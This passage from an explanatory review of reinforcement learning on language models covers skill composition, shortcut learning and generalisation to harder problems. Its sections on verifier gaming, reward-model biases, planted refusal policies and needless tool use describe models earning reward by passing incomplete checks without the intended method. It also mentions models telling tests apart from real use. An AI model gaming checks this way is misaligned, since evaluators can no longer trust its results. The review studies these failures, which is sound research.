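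This view does not explain why reinforcement learning on combinations worked for Yuan and colleagues but failed for Krishnamurthy and colleagues when SFT had no combinations. The most likely reason is that the starting difficulty differed. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve. If it solved 10% of them, a group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success 81% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three parts and used groups of eight. If their model solved one such problem in a thousand, a group would contain a success only 0.8% of the time. Two-part examples in SFT would have raised that rate.

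On this reading, the two results agree, and both fit the edge of competence that Zhang and colleagues describe. But the experiments also differ in model size (8 billion parameters against 1.5 billion), number of training problems (50,000 against about 1,000) and the KL penalty, which only Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. A further run could test the explanation by starting the 1.5B model on two-part problems, with none included in SFT, and moving to three parts once it succeeds. If the model still failed, starting difficulty would not be the whole reason.

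Reinforcement learning probably succeeded on ball simulation because the task requires an easier kind of combination than many of OMEGA's problems do. A program that simulates motion step by step can include gravity and a rotating container by adding both to the same loop, and public code contains many simulations that combine such features. OMEGA's problems often require the model to notice that a method for whole numbers also applies to polynomials. The exceptions in OMEGA, which involve conceptually close skills, also support this explanation. However, the explanation came after the results, and a fair test would need features that have no counterpart in published code.

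DELTA used models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the other experiments used none larger than 8 billion. The pretraining data for frontier systems probably covers more of the component skills, and developers train these systems on long tasks that require many skills together, so the conditions for combining skills should hold more often. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the training data.

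### Whether a new combination is a new skill

Yuan and colleagues define new skills as reasoning strategies that solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. By that definition, their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach new skills. They draw on the psychologist John Anderson's account of human learning, in which people acquire a skill by combining simpler ones until the combination becomes routine. For example, someone who can steer, brake and read road signs separately still has to learn to do them together in order to drive.

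With 25 functions there are 625 ordered pairs and nearly 10 million sequences of five, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also improved on functions that had never appeared in its reinforcement learning, which suggests it learned a general procedure for handling nested functions.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prefer to say that reinforcement learning refines reasoning patterns from earlier training. One reason for this narrower description is that defining novelty as a combination of known parts can be too broad. Proofs combine known symbols and programs combine known commands, so almost any correct answer would count as new if the parts were small enough. Another reason is that the model may have already learned how to combine the parts. For example, a model trained on millions of nested function calls does not need a reward to learn that the inner call comes first.

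The string experiment does not rule out this second objection. Its first stage trained the model on about 116,000 prompts, each with exactly one function. When the model later failed on pairs, it usually handled one function and ignored the other, as one would expect if that stage had taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning on pairs might then have restored an ability that Llama had before the experiment. The same could be true of Countdown, where SFT used only two-number puzzles. To find out, researchers could give the original Llama model the function definitions in the prompt and ask for compositions of three, four and five functions. If it handled the nesting correctly, reinforcement learning had probably restored an old skill. If it made the same errors as the fine-tuned model, the case for a new skill would be much stronger.

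## Why reward can favour surface resemblance over structure

Surface resemblance is similarity in wording, topic or format, rather than in the steps needed to solve a problem. Prompts with one function and prompts with two contain the same kind of names and the same request, but they need different steps. A model that was trained on one function per prompt and ignores the second function in a longer prompt may be reacting to how the prompt looks.

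Reinforcement learning can favour surface resemblance because the reward depends on the result. When an answer is right, the update strengthens whatever led the model to choose its method. That may have been the relations between the quantities in the problem, or just a word that often appears in problems of that type. If the model comes to rely on the word, it has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with reward in training but does not make the method right.

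The model may pick a routine because a prompt looks like earlier prompts on which that routine earned rewards, even if the reward is a perfectly accurate check. The reward itself may also be higher for answers that look like approved ones, as with a reward model fitted to human preferences or a score for similarity to a reference answer.

### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose every training prompt is a word problem that needs either multiplication or division. The model does both without error, so it only has to choose between them. Problems with the word "each" usually need multiplication ("five boxes with six apples each"), and problems without it usually need division. This cue is right for 95% of prompts. One exception is "30 apples are shared so that each child gets six", which needs division.

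One policy follows the cue and earns an average reward of 0.95. Another follows the structure by working out how the quantities are related, but it gets this right only 80% of the time.

| Policy | Prompts where the cue is right (95%) | Exceptions (5%) | Average in training | Average if the cue is reversed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Follows the structure | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

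Following the cue earns 0.20 more reward on ordinary prompts and 0.80 less on the exceptions. Ordinary prompts make up 95% of the total, so following the cue earns 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.15 more on average.

At the start, a model might do some of each, following the cue in a share w of its rollouts and the structure in the rest. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed mixtures of this kind. They assumed that training changes only the shares and leaves the policies themselves alone, and proved that the share of any policy earning less than the best one shrinks towards zero. With two policies, the log-odds of following the cue grow at a rate of

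2 · w · (1 − w) · (0.95 − 0.80)

so the cue gains ground from any starting mixture, and fastest when the two policies are equally common.

A model that always read the structure correctly would earn a higher reward, 1.00. But the model gets better at reading structure only through rollouts in which it tries to, and these become rare. Suppose 99% of rollouts follow the cue and each group has eight rollouts. On an ordinary prompt, a rollout fails only if it follows the structure and gets it wrong. The probability of this is 0.002, so 98% of groups are entirely correct. On an exception, the probability that a rollout succeeds is 0.008, so 94% of groups are entirely wrong. GRPO makes no update from these groups because all the rewards within each one are equal.

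The few groups with mixed rewards still favour the cue. In a pass through 1,000 prompts, about 15 groups on ordinary prompts contain a failure, which counts against following the structure, while only about three groups on exceptions contain a success, which counts in its favour. Adding more ordinary prompts would not help, because following the structure can beat following the cue only on the exceptions.

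The cue-following policy would score 0.95 on a held-out test drawn from the same source as the training prompts, so the test would not expose the shortcut. The policy would score 0.50 if "each" appeared at random, and 0.05 if the cue were usually wrong. It would still be able to read structure, because on a prompt where the cue is wrong, the mixture above succeeds on 0.8% of attempts, and 256 attempts would include at least one success 87% of the time. A shortcut can therefore look like a complete failure when measured by pass@1 but a small one when measured by pass@256.

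Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that when two policies earn the same reward, training widens the lead of the more common one. So if the surface cue gives the right answer on every training prompt and the model can also read the structure perfectly, which one it learns to rely on depends on which it already tended to use.

Real networks are more complicated than this because the two policies share weights, and a model can also combine them by following the cue unless the structure clearly contradicts it. If the model's accuracy in reading structure rose from 80% to above 95% before the structural policy became rare, that policy would come to dominate.

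### Which cues a model picks up

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the idea. It used film reviews and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model had to continue a review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively otherwise. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of the continuation, and the optimiser was PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

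In one task, the target feature was the word "film" instead of "movie". Most training prompts began with either "A film review" or "Movie review", so in those prompts the opening "A" predicted the reward as well as "film" did. The researchers then added a chosen share of prompts that began with "A movie review", where the "A" was misleading.

They called a feature extractable if a classifier could easily learn to detect it from the model's internal representation of the text. They measured this by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs fewer bits. The opening "A" took 113 bits and the word "film" took 174, so the opening "A", which was the misleading feature, was easier to detect.

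| Target feature | Misleading feature | Bits for misleading feature ÷ bits for target | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The last column gives the share of training prompts that had to contain the misleading feature without the target before the model scored well on such prompts. The harder the target was to detect, the more of these counterexamples the model needed. The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles swapped, so the result probably didn't come from a peculiarity of hyphens or spaces.

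A 5% share of counterexamples corrected the model in the rating task, but in the constructed case the model still follows the cue with the same share. One likely reason is that training in the rating task started from a version of GPT-2 with no strong leaning towards positive or negative reviews, so its samples would keep including both kinds of continuation, even on the counterexamples. The classifier also gave graded scores, so two unsatisfactory continuations could still earn different rewards.

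The correction was often incomplete. Training never included prompts with the target feature alone, such as "Film review", and in most tasks the model handled these poorly however many counterexamples it had seen. Cruz and colleagues suggest it may have learned a separate response for each kind of training prompt. They excluded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, and tested only one pair of features at a time. The results are good evidence of a tendency in GPT-2, but we can infer little from them about how strong it is in a modern model.

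In *Spurious Tool Use*, a more recent experiment, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B access to web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it with GRPO for 30 steps on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics questions, rewarding only correct final answers. In each run, they attached a marker to all the factual questions during training, then added the same marker to mathematics questions at test time. The marker gave no information about whether a search was needed.

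| Marker | DeepMath questions with a search: no marker | DeepMath: marker | GSM8K questions with a search: no marker | GSM8K: marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label resembling an entry in a web index | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

When the model had trained on the same questions without markers, adding one at test time raised the search rate by less than two percentage points. The shortcut therefore came from training with markers. An evaluator who checked only final answers could easily miss it, because the web-index label lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on DeepMath and 1.4 on GSM8K.

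Markers that suggested code, such as the header of a Python notebook, had no comparable effect when attached to the mathematics questions in training. The likely reason is that the model learned little from those questions, and without a gain in reward from using a tool, it had nothing to associate with the markers. Its validation accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy in mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

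The marker's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put the code markers on factual questions, which the model learned to answer by searching, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The model seems to connect a label with searching more easily if the label already suggests the web than if it suggests Python. This fits the finding by Cruz and colleagues that earlier training affects which features a model picks up, though here the markers differ in what they suggest rather than in how hard they are to detect.

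Yang and colleagues then varied how reliably a marker went with factual questions, using the instruction to put the answer between tags.

| Share of marked training questions that were factual | Increase in searches on DeepMath (points) | Increase on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

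The shortcut almost disappeared between 80% and 70%. The constructed case also has a threshold at 80%, but only because its structure-following policy is right 80% of the time. If that policy were more accurate, the cue would have to be more reliable for reward to favour it. The table covers only one marker and one 7-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't establish a general threshold. Each level also had only a single training run, so chance could have moved the drop by one level or more.

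Training with 1% or 5% counterexamples was sometimes enough to remove GPT-2's shortcut, while the tool-using model kept its shortcut with 20%. Much of this difference may come from how much reward each model lost by following its shortcut. When GPT-2 followed the wrong feature, it wrote a review with the wrong sentiment and lost most of the reward. The tool-using model could make a needless search, ignore the result and still get full reward.

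### One question with two labels

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, presented at ICLR 2026, describes an extreme case of what can happen when training stops selecting a routine: training on questions with one label destroyed performance on the same questions with another label. Barzdukas and colleagues give the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

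The researchers began with Gemma 3 1B Instruct and multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". They wrote example answers in two styles. Answers beginning "I am Alice" were correct under label A and refusals under label B. Answers beginning "I am Bob" were the reverse. After SFT on 1,500 such examples, the model used each name about half the time.

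The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to 480 questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of names. After training, the model began almost every answer with "I am Alice". Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect. The original Gemma model had answered about 65% of these questions correctly, so the fall to zero was not due to a lack of knowledge.

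Accuracy under label B fell even though no training prompt carried that label. The model writes the name first, and the name determines whether it answers or refuses. Reward made the model more likely to open with "I am Alice" in general, including under label B, where that opening leads to a refusal.

The same pattern appeared with larger models, up to Gemma 3 27B, and when the researchers replaced the labels with two sets of questions, one on reading comprehension and one on science. In another version, they planted policies that each answered questions marked with years up to a cutoff of 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, and then on 2026 questions, moved the model to the next policy each time, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. This is not very surprising, because none of the planted policies answered 2027 questions.

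These experiments show that a reward selects among existing routines by their results on the training prompts, regardless of what those routines do on other prompts. They cannot show how often reinforcement learning would link labels to refusals by itself, because SFT had already created that link. Barzdukas and colleagues present the work as an existence proof and acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different.

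### Right results without the intended method

A model can also learn a shortcut that works because of what the check leaves out, even when the prompt contains no special cue. If the reward depends only on a final number, training will reinforce any routine that tends to produce the right number.

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied this with two problems whose full solutions a program can check. One was a scheduling problem, in which the model must choose as many activities as possible without overlaps, given their start and finish times. A standard method is to sort the activities by finish time, then go down the list and take each one that starts no earlier than the last chosen one ends.

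The other task was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which means picking as many numbers as possible so that they rise from left to right. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the longest is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is 3. The longest unbroken run of rising numbers also has length 3, so a model that only counted the run would earn the same reward. In 797, 335, 452, 100, 606, the right answer is still 3, but counting the longest unbroken run gives 2.

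Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 instances of each problem, every one with a single best solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on lists of lengths absent from training. When they rewarded only the right number, the two problems gave different results.

In scheduling, rewarding the model only for the right number of activities also improved its schedules. The researchers drew 256 answers per problem and took the most common one. The share of problems for which this answer gave the right number of activities rose from about 24% to 68%, and the share for which it listed the right activities rose from 0.4% to 34%.

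On the subsequence task, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only short final answers. It stated the right length more consistently but still did poorly at finding the numbers that make up the subsequence. The researchers tried to preserve the reasoning by adding a small bonus for the correct format. The answers stayed long, but nearly all now contained Python code, which the model did not work through to reach its result.

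Alam and Rastogi tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of each list, such as the share of neighbouring pairs that rise. A statistical model using these features explained almost none of the variation in the base model's answers but 74% of it after training. The researchers take this as a sign of heuristics. However, the figures were similar, 78% and 84%, for models they had rewarded for finding the actual subsequence, and those models found it much more often. Some of the features were themselves approximate solutions, so they should predict even a perfect solver's answers fairly well. The gap between how often the model gets the length right and how often it gets the subsequence right is better evidence of a shortcut.

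Rewarding the full solution reduced that gap. For subsequences, the share of problems with the right selection rose from about 8% to about 40%, and for scheduling it rose from 34% to about 72%. Even with this reward, the models that solved scheduling problems often began with a list of activities that they presented as sorted, but only about 2% of these lists were in the right order. Alam and Rastogi infer that the sorting did not drive the schedule. That is plausible but not certain, because one can find the next activity to finish without writing out the whole order.

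The researchers also rewarded the sorting step by itself. The model then gave the sorted list as its final answer, including overlapping activities, and almost every schedule was wrong. After 30 such updates, the model could no longer recover when the researchers switched to rewarding the correct number of activities. By then, correct answers were presumably so rare that nearly every group received no reward.

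In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an incomplete check more directly by changing only the check. In their task, a model reads descriptions of trains and has to write a rule for which of them travel east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak check tests only whether the output gives the right direction for the trains in the prompt, so an output can pass by relying on the trains' names, without any rule. A stricter check renames the trains first, so a rule about colours still works but anything tied to the old names fails.

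The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which had already been through SFT and preference training, for about 500 steps each. One copy was rewarded using the weak check and the other using the strict check. The first copy's scores on the two checks stayed close until about step 250. Its weak-check score then kept rising while its strict-check score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the copy rewarded using the strict check. Each setup was run only once, but this is the clearest evidence among these studies that an incomplete check can cause a shortcut and that a better check can prevent it.

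Their survey of finished models, all from 2025 or earlier, gives less clear evidence. The researchers counted the answers that passed the weak check but failed the strict one, out of 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano gave 368, GPT-5 mini with high reasoning effort gave 83, and GPT-5 gave 4. Models trained without RLVR gave none, but neither did two Olmo 3 models trained with it, so RLVR does not always produce this shortcut. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Within the GPT-5 family, the least capable model used the shortcut most, as one would expect if reward favours a shortcut most when the intended method seldom succeeds.

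### Rewards for looking like a good answer

Some rewards include resemblance in the score, the simplest by comparing an answer with a reference text. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris" and the score is the share of its words that an answer contains, "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 5/6 and "Paris" scores 1/6. If both answers appeared in the same group, GRPO would make the wrong one more likely. Practical measures are more refined, but any score based on overlapping wording can rank a wrong answer above a right one.

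A reward model can learn something similar from human judgements. Developers usually fit it to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(answer 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the model assigns. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, perhaps because longer answers tend to be more complete. A reward model that could detect only which answer is longer would fit these data best by giving the longer one a reward higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A policy trained on this reward gets a higher reward whenever its answer is longer, including in the 30% of cases where people would prefer the shorter answer.

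Actual reward models use much more than length. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) examined what reward models rely on when judging answers they have not seen. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on two collections of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. They repeated the training on 25 subsets of each collection, with every pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five.

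For each pair, they compared the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice in these two situations:

memorisation = (average probability after training on the pair) − (average probability without it)

Suppose people preferred a one-line answer to a long one. If the models give that preference a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.3 when trained without it, the pair's memorisation is the difference, 0.6. The models can reproduce the judgement after training on it, but would not have predicted it from the other training data.

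Pairs in which people preferred the longer, more complex or more compliant answer were easy for the reward models, even without training on those pairs. The models tended to need to memorise pairs that went against these patterns, such as those in which people preferred a refusal or a very brief answer. In the smaller collection, which contained answers from 21 language models, the reward models' judgements depended strongly on which language model had written an answer. The reward models had apparently learned the styles of the language models that people tended to like.

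During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers that were not in the reward model's training data. Memorised exceptions are of little use for scoring these answers, so the reward model relies on general patterns, including superficial ones. Verhoeven and colleagues did not train a policy to confirm this, and they describe their findings as associations, not causes. A smaller set of runs with a larger Llama model supported the same conclusions.

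How much harm this does is uncertain. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several groups that replaced reward models with simpler scores based on surface features and often saw little loss in the quality of the trained models. Surface features may be a fair guide to quality when the reference answers are good. But it may also be that the reward models measured little else, or that the evaluations favoured the same features.

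One proposed remedy penalises the reward model for tracking known shortcuts. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), Ye, Zheng and Zhang add a term to the reward model's training objective that grows with the squared correlation between rewards and features such as length or an agreeable tone. They report that the reward model is more accurate on preference data unlike its training set, and that policies trained with it rely less on shortcuts. However, the shortcuts have to be identified in advance, and the penalty could also remove a legitimate signal, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it says more.

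### Imitation learns shortcuts too

SFT can also favour surface resemblance over structure. Earlier work found that models trained with SFT prefer features they can easily extract, and Cruz and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether this also held for reinforcement learning. In the experiment with labelled questions, SFT taught the model to refuse or answer according to a label. So a failure on prompts that look different does not by itself show that reward was responsible.

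The two methods may still differ in how well they correct a shortcut, because SFT supplies the right answer on every exception, even if the model would never have written it. Let p be the probability that the model chooses the right operation. Imitating the correct choice pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − p, while maximising the expected reward does so in proportion to p(1 − p). When p is 0.008, as on the exceptions in the constructed case, the push from imitation is 125 times as strong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows this gap, but only in groups that contain a success.

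SFT and reinforcement learning also lead to different final behaviour. Under SFT, a model that could see only the cue would learn to choose the suggested operation 95% of the time, matching the examples. Its average reward would be 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Choosing the suggested operation every time would raise the average to 0.95, so reinforcement learning pushes the model to stop sampling the alternative, which removes the samples that could later correct the mistake. Cruz and colleagues saw some sign of a similar difference. When the target was hard to detect and counterexamples were common, their model began to fail on prompts that contained both features, and the failure was much larger than in the earlier work on SFT. The two studies used different tasks, though, so the comparison is rough.

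A better reward can remove some shortcuts while still using reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. The increase in searches caused by the markers fell from as much as 39 points to at most 0.3, and accuracy in mathematics did not fall. Both this penalty and the stricter check on rules about trains work because the researchers knew what the shortcut was.

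Some skills learned from reward do not depend on surface resemblance. Reinforcement learning on pairs of string functions helped Llama-3.1-8B with Countdown, although prompts about meaningless function names look nothing like prompts about reaching a target number. The scheduling model also improved on lists of unfamiliar lengths when its reward scored only the number of activities.

### When resemblance wins

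Reward thus has a tendency to favour surface resemblance under certain conditions. Let c be the share of training prompts on which the cue is right, s the average reward for following the structure, and d the average reward that the cue-following policy still gets when the cue is wrong. If following a correct cue always earns 1, training favours the cue when

c + (1 − c) · d > s

In the constructed case, c is 0.95, d is 0 and s is 0.80. More varied prompts reduce c, and a stricter check reduces d. For a needless web search, d may be close to 1. If d is 0.98 and the cue is right 80% of the time, a policy that follows the cue earns 0.996. A policy that always chose the right tool would earn only 0.004 more, so training would correct the shortcut slowly if at all.

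Greater ability can increase or decrease a model's reliance on surface cues. A model that gets better at carrying out a routine gets more reward from any cue that triggers it, which is why Yang and colleagues warn that more capable agents may be more prone to shortcuts. But getting better at recognising which routine a problem needs raises s, which reduces the cue's advantage. The inequality omits how easily the model detects each feature and which habits it starts with, and these matter most when the rewards are nearly equal.

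It is hard to predict whether reward will favour surface cues or structure in the frontier systems of 2026. Their developers train them on many kinds of task, so a single cue is less likely to give the right answer on nearly all of them, and the models are better at following structure. But they may also notice subtler cues. Barzdukas and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can often distinguish an artificial test from real use, and that distinction could itself become a cue. Most of the training experiments here used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and cues that researchers had planted, so they show how such a shortcut can form but not how often it does in a large, varied training run.

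Outsiders can test whether a finished model relies on a particular cue without knowing how its developers trained it. They can add the cue to problems where it should make no difference, or remove it from problems where it usually appears, and compare the model's methods and final answers with and without it. This only detects reliance on cues that someone has thought to test.

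## Harder problems of the trained kind

A problem can get harder without changing in kind, for example when its numbers get larger or its solution takes more steps. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, training on easy instances should help with harder ones only if the base model sometimes solves them. If it teaches procedures, the gain should carry over to much larger instances. If it extends existing skills, the gain should continue as problems get harder until the model can no longer apply those skills.

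Accuracy alone seldom shows which of these predictions is right, because errors build up over a long solution. Suppose one wrong step makes the final answer wrong, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 98%.

| Steps in the solution | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 200 | Practically 0% | 2% |

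This model uses the same method as before but makes fewer errors. It now solves a third of the 50-step problems, which it almost never solved before, but still fails nearly all the 200-step ones. A gain on harder problems therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a new procedure, and a model with a low score may still be using the right one.

### Uneven gains in OMEGA

In OMEGA's exploratory tests, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems at complexity levels 1 and 2, then tested it on those levels and on level 3. The gains carried over to level 3 much better in logic puzzles than in geometry. On logic puzzles, where the base model scored about 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on the trained levels and 53 on level 3. In geometry, where it scored below 15%, accuracy rose by 31 points on the trained levels and 8 on level 3. Sun and colleagues suggest that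 pretraining may have included too little geometry.

The result for greatest common divisors is worse. A standard method is to divide the larger number by the smaller, then keep dividing the last divisor by the last remainder until the remainder is 0. For 21385 and 2961, the remainders are 658, 329 and 0, so the answer is 329, the last remainder before 0. The method works for numbers of any size, but training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 only from 6% to 10%. Accuracy on level 5 was 3% before training, and it was still 3% after training on either levels 1 and 2 or levels 1 to 4.

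Sun and colleagues found no consistent relation between the base model's starting accuracy and the size of the gain. Each run used only 1,000 training problems, so a longer run might have done better. The scores also don't show whether the model stopped using a sound method on larger numbers or still used one but made mistakes.

### Working backwards from a function's output

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) designed a task that shows how a model solves it. They reversed the string problems of Yuan and colleagues, so the model sees a function's code and an output and has to find several inputs that produce that output.

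One of their functions replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. One way to find a string that produces 3531 is to work backwards. The changes between digits have to cancel out over a full circuit of the string, which happens only if both 3s go in one direction and the 5 and the 1 go in the other. Starting from 3 and going down first gives 3052, and starting from 4 gives 4163. Pang and Wang call this method derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess a whole string, apply the function and try again if the result is wrong. Only 10 of the 10,000 four-digit strings are solutions, so a random guess works once in a thousand tries on average.

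Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions that can give the same output for different inputs. They used 18 for training and held out 6 for testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 200 updates on outputs of four to six digits, asking for two answers each time. Their in-distribution test kept these settings but used the held-out functions, which involve similar operations.

Four further tests made the task harder:

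- More answers: the model had to find three to six inputs.
- Longer outputs: the output had six to ten digits.
- Both: the problems combined longer outputs with more answers.
- Length change: new functions produced an output one digit longer or shorter than the input.

The trained model scored about 90% in distribution and more than 80% when it had to find more answers. Its accuracy fell further in the other tests, to 6% when the length changed. It used derivation in 85% of its answers in distribution but in fewer than half in the three harder tests. Most failures were loops in which the model kept trying digits until it ran out of tokens. Pang and Wang call this reasoning-strategy collapse. They argue that neither a weak base model nor a faulty reward can explain it, because the same model had solved the easier problems by a sound method.

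The 6% score on the length-change test reflects several difficulties, not just the change in length. All six of the test's functions use arithmetic modulo 5, which is not in the list of training functions. The example Pang and Wang print from the test also has a nine-digit output and asks for three answers.

### Labelling the strategy

Pang and Wang used another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to label each answer as derivation or enumeration. They labelled 100 answers by hand, and their labels matched the model's on 96. With a sample of that size, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%, but even that rate would be too small to explain the changes they found.

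A more serious problem is that the labels depend partly on whether the model succeeds. The judge had a third category for answers that get stuck repeating themselves, and was instructed to use it even when an answer began with a valid derivation. Pang and Wang then counted these answers as enumeration. The derivation share therefore falls when a model starts to derive, fails at unfamiliar arithmetic and repeats itself until the end. Some of the apparent change in strategy may be a result of failure rather than its cause. Showing the judge only the first part of each answer would avoid much of this problem.

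The labels also force mixed answers into one of two groups. An answer counts as derivation if the model derives most digits and tries several values for the rest, so the amount of guessing within that category could change as problems get harder without changing the labels.

### Why problems with one answer help

Pang and Wang restored derivation with training problems that look less like the test. They added functions that give a different output for every input, so each problem has exactly one answer. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. If the output is 3531, the solver can find the input without choosing between possibilities, by subtracting 1 from each digit to get 2420 and then reversing that to get 0242.

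A second model, trained on equal numbers of one-answer and several-answer problems, scored about the same as the first in distribution but did much better on length change in all three runs.

| Run | Accuracy: several-answer problems only | Accuracy: mixed training | Derivation: several-answer problems only | Derivation: mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
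| Repeat 1 | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Repeat 2 | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The change in strategy accounts for only part of the improvement. In the main run, the first model attempted a derivation in 48% of cases but scored only 6%, so at most about one derivation in eight succeeded. At that success rate, the second model, which attempted a derivation in 92% of cases, would have scored about 11% instead of 25%, so it must also have carried out its derivations better.

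Pang and Wang explain the change in terms of information. If there are S possible answers and S* of them are correct, finding a correct one takes

log₂(S / S*) bits

This is log₂(10,000/10), or about 10 bits, in the first example and about 13.3 bits in the one-answer example. A wrong guess rules out one string in 10,000, which provides almost no information. But once the first digit is fixed, knowing that the second differs from it by 3 leaves at most two of ten possible values, which provides at least 2.3 bits. A method that gains more information per step can solve larger problems before the model runs out of tokens.

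Pang and Wang compare GRPO with an ideal update, in which each token's advantage is the amount by which it changes p, the chance that the unfinished answer will end up correct. A deduction that raises p from 0.2 to 0.5 has an advantage of 0.3, while a failed guess leaves p almost unchanged. GRPO gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage, but Pang and Wang prove that, with large groups, its average update points in the same direction as the ideal one. Rewarding only the result can therefore strengthen sound reasoning, as in Wen and colleagues' theorem. When a problem has only one answer, guessing succeeds less often, which widens the gap between deduction and guessing.

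The theorem is sound, but it applies to anything that raises the chance of success on training prompts, including a shortcut. It can explain why a model learns derivation in training, but not why the model would keep deriving on unfamiliar functions. The first model already derived most of the time in distribution, so reward had favoured derivation in its training too.

The experiments are better evidence. Cutting the token limit from about 8,000 to 5,000 and forbidding certain digits in the answer, which should both penalise guessing, also increased derivation. Adding more several-answer functions did not help, so the benefit of one-answer problems did not come from variety alone. One-answer problems still helped with a different set of functions, which the model found easier. But the model trained without them did better on the harder tests than it had with the original set, so the size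 of the collapse depends on the functions.

The model trained on a mix in which three-quarters of the problems had one answer used derivation more often than the model trained on an equal mix, but scored lower. Pang and Wang examined 128 problems on which models trained on different mixes disagreed, and found that mistakes in carrying out the method spoiled 32.8% of this model's answers, compared with 24.2% for the equal mix. It gave too few answers in 11.7% of cases. It had practised the method but had too little practice at finding several solutions.

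Pang and Wang also tried to predict each model's strategy from its internal activations. For the model trained only on several-answer problems, they could do this better than chance before it had written any reasoning. For the mixed model, they could do so only after it had gone through the function's code in writing. They suggest that the first model may choose a strategy before it analyses the problem, which would fit a habit triggered by surface cues. But both models process the whole prompt before they write anything, so an early choice could still be based on the content of the problem.

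### Similar failures in other models

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from early 2025, also calculated less as problems got harder. Sun and colleagues studied its wrong answers to OMEGA questions about the rank of a matrix, which it could have found by a routine calculation. Calculation made up about 65% of the reasoning at level 1 but less than 40% at level 7, while guesses about the answer became more common. The calculations R1 did carry out were more accurate at the higher levels, so poor arithmetic was not the only cause of failure. Without a comparison to the model before reinforcement learning, nobody can say whether the training caused this pattern.

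Models trained by imitation, like those trained by reinforcement learning, can fail to extend a method to longer problems. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) describes SFT of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on a bracket-matching task with strings of at most 40 symbols. The model did poorly on longer strings.

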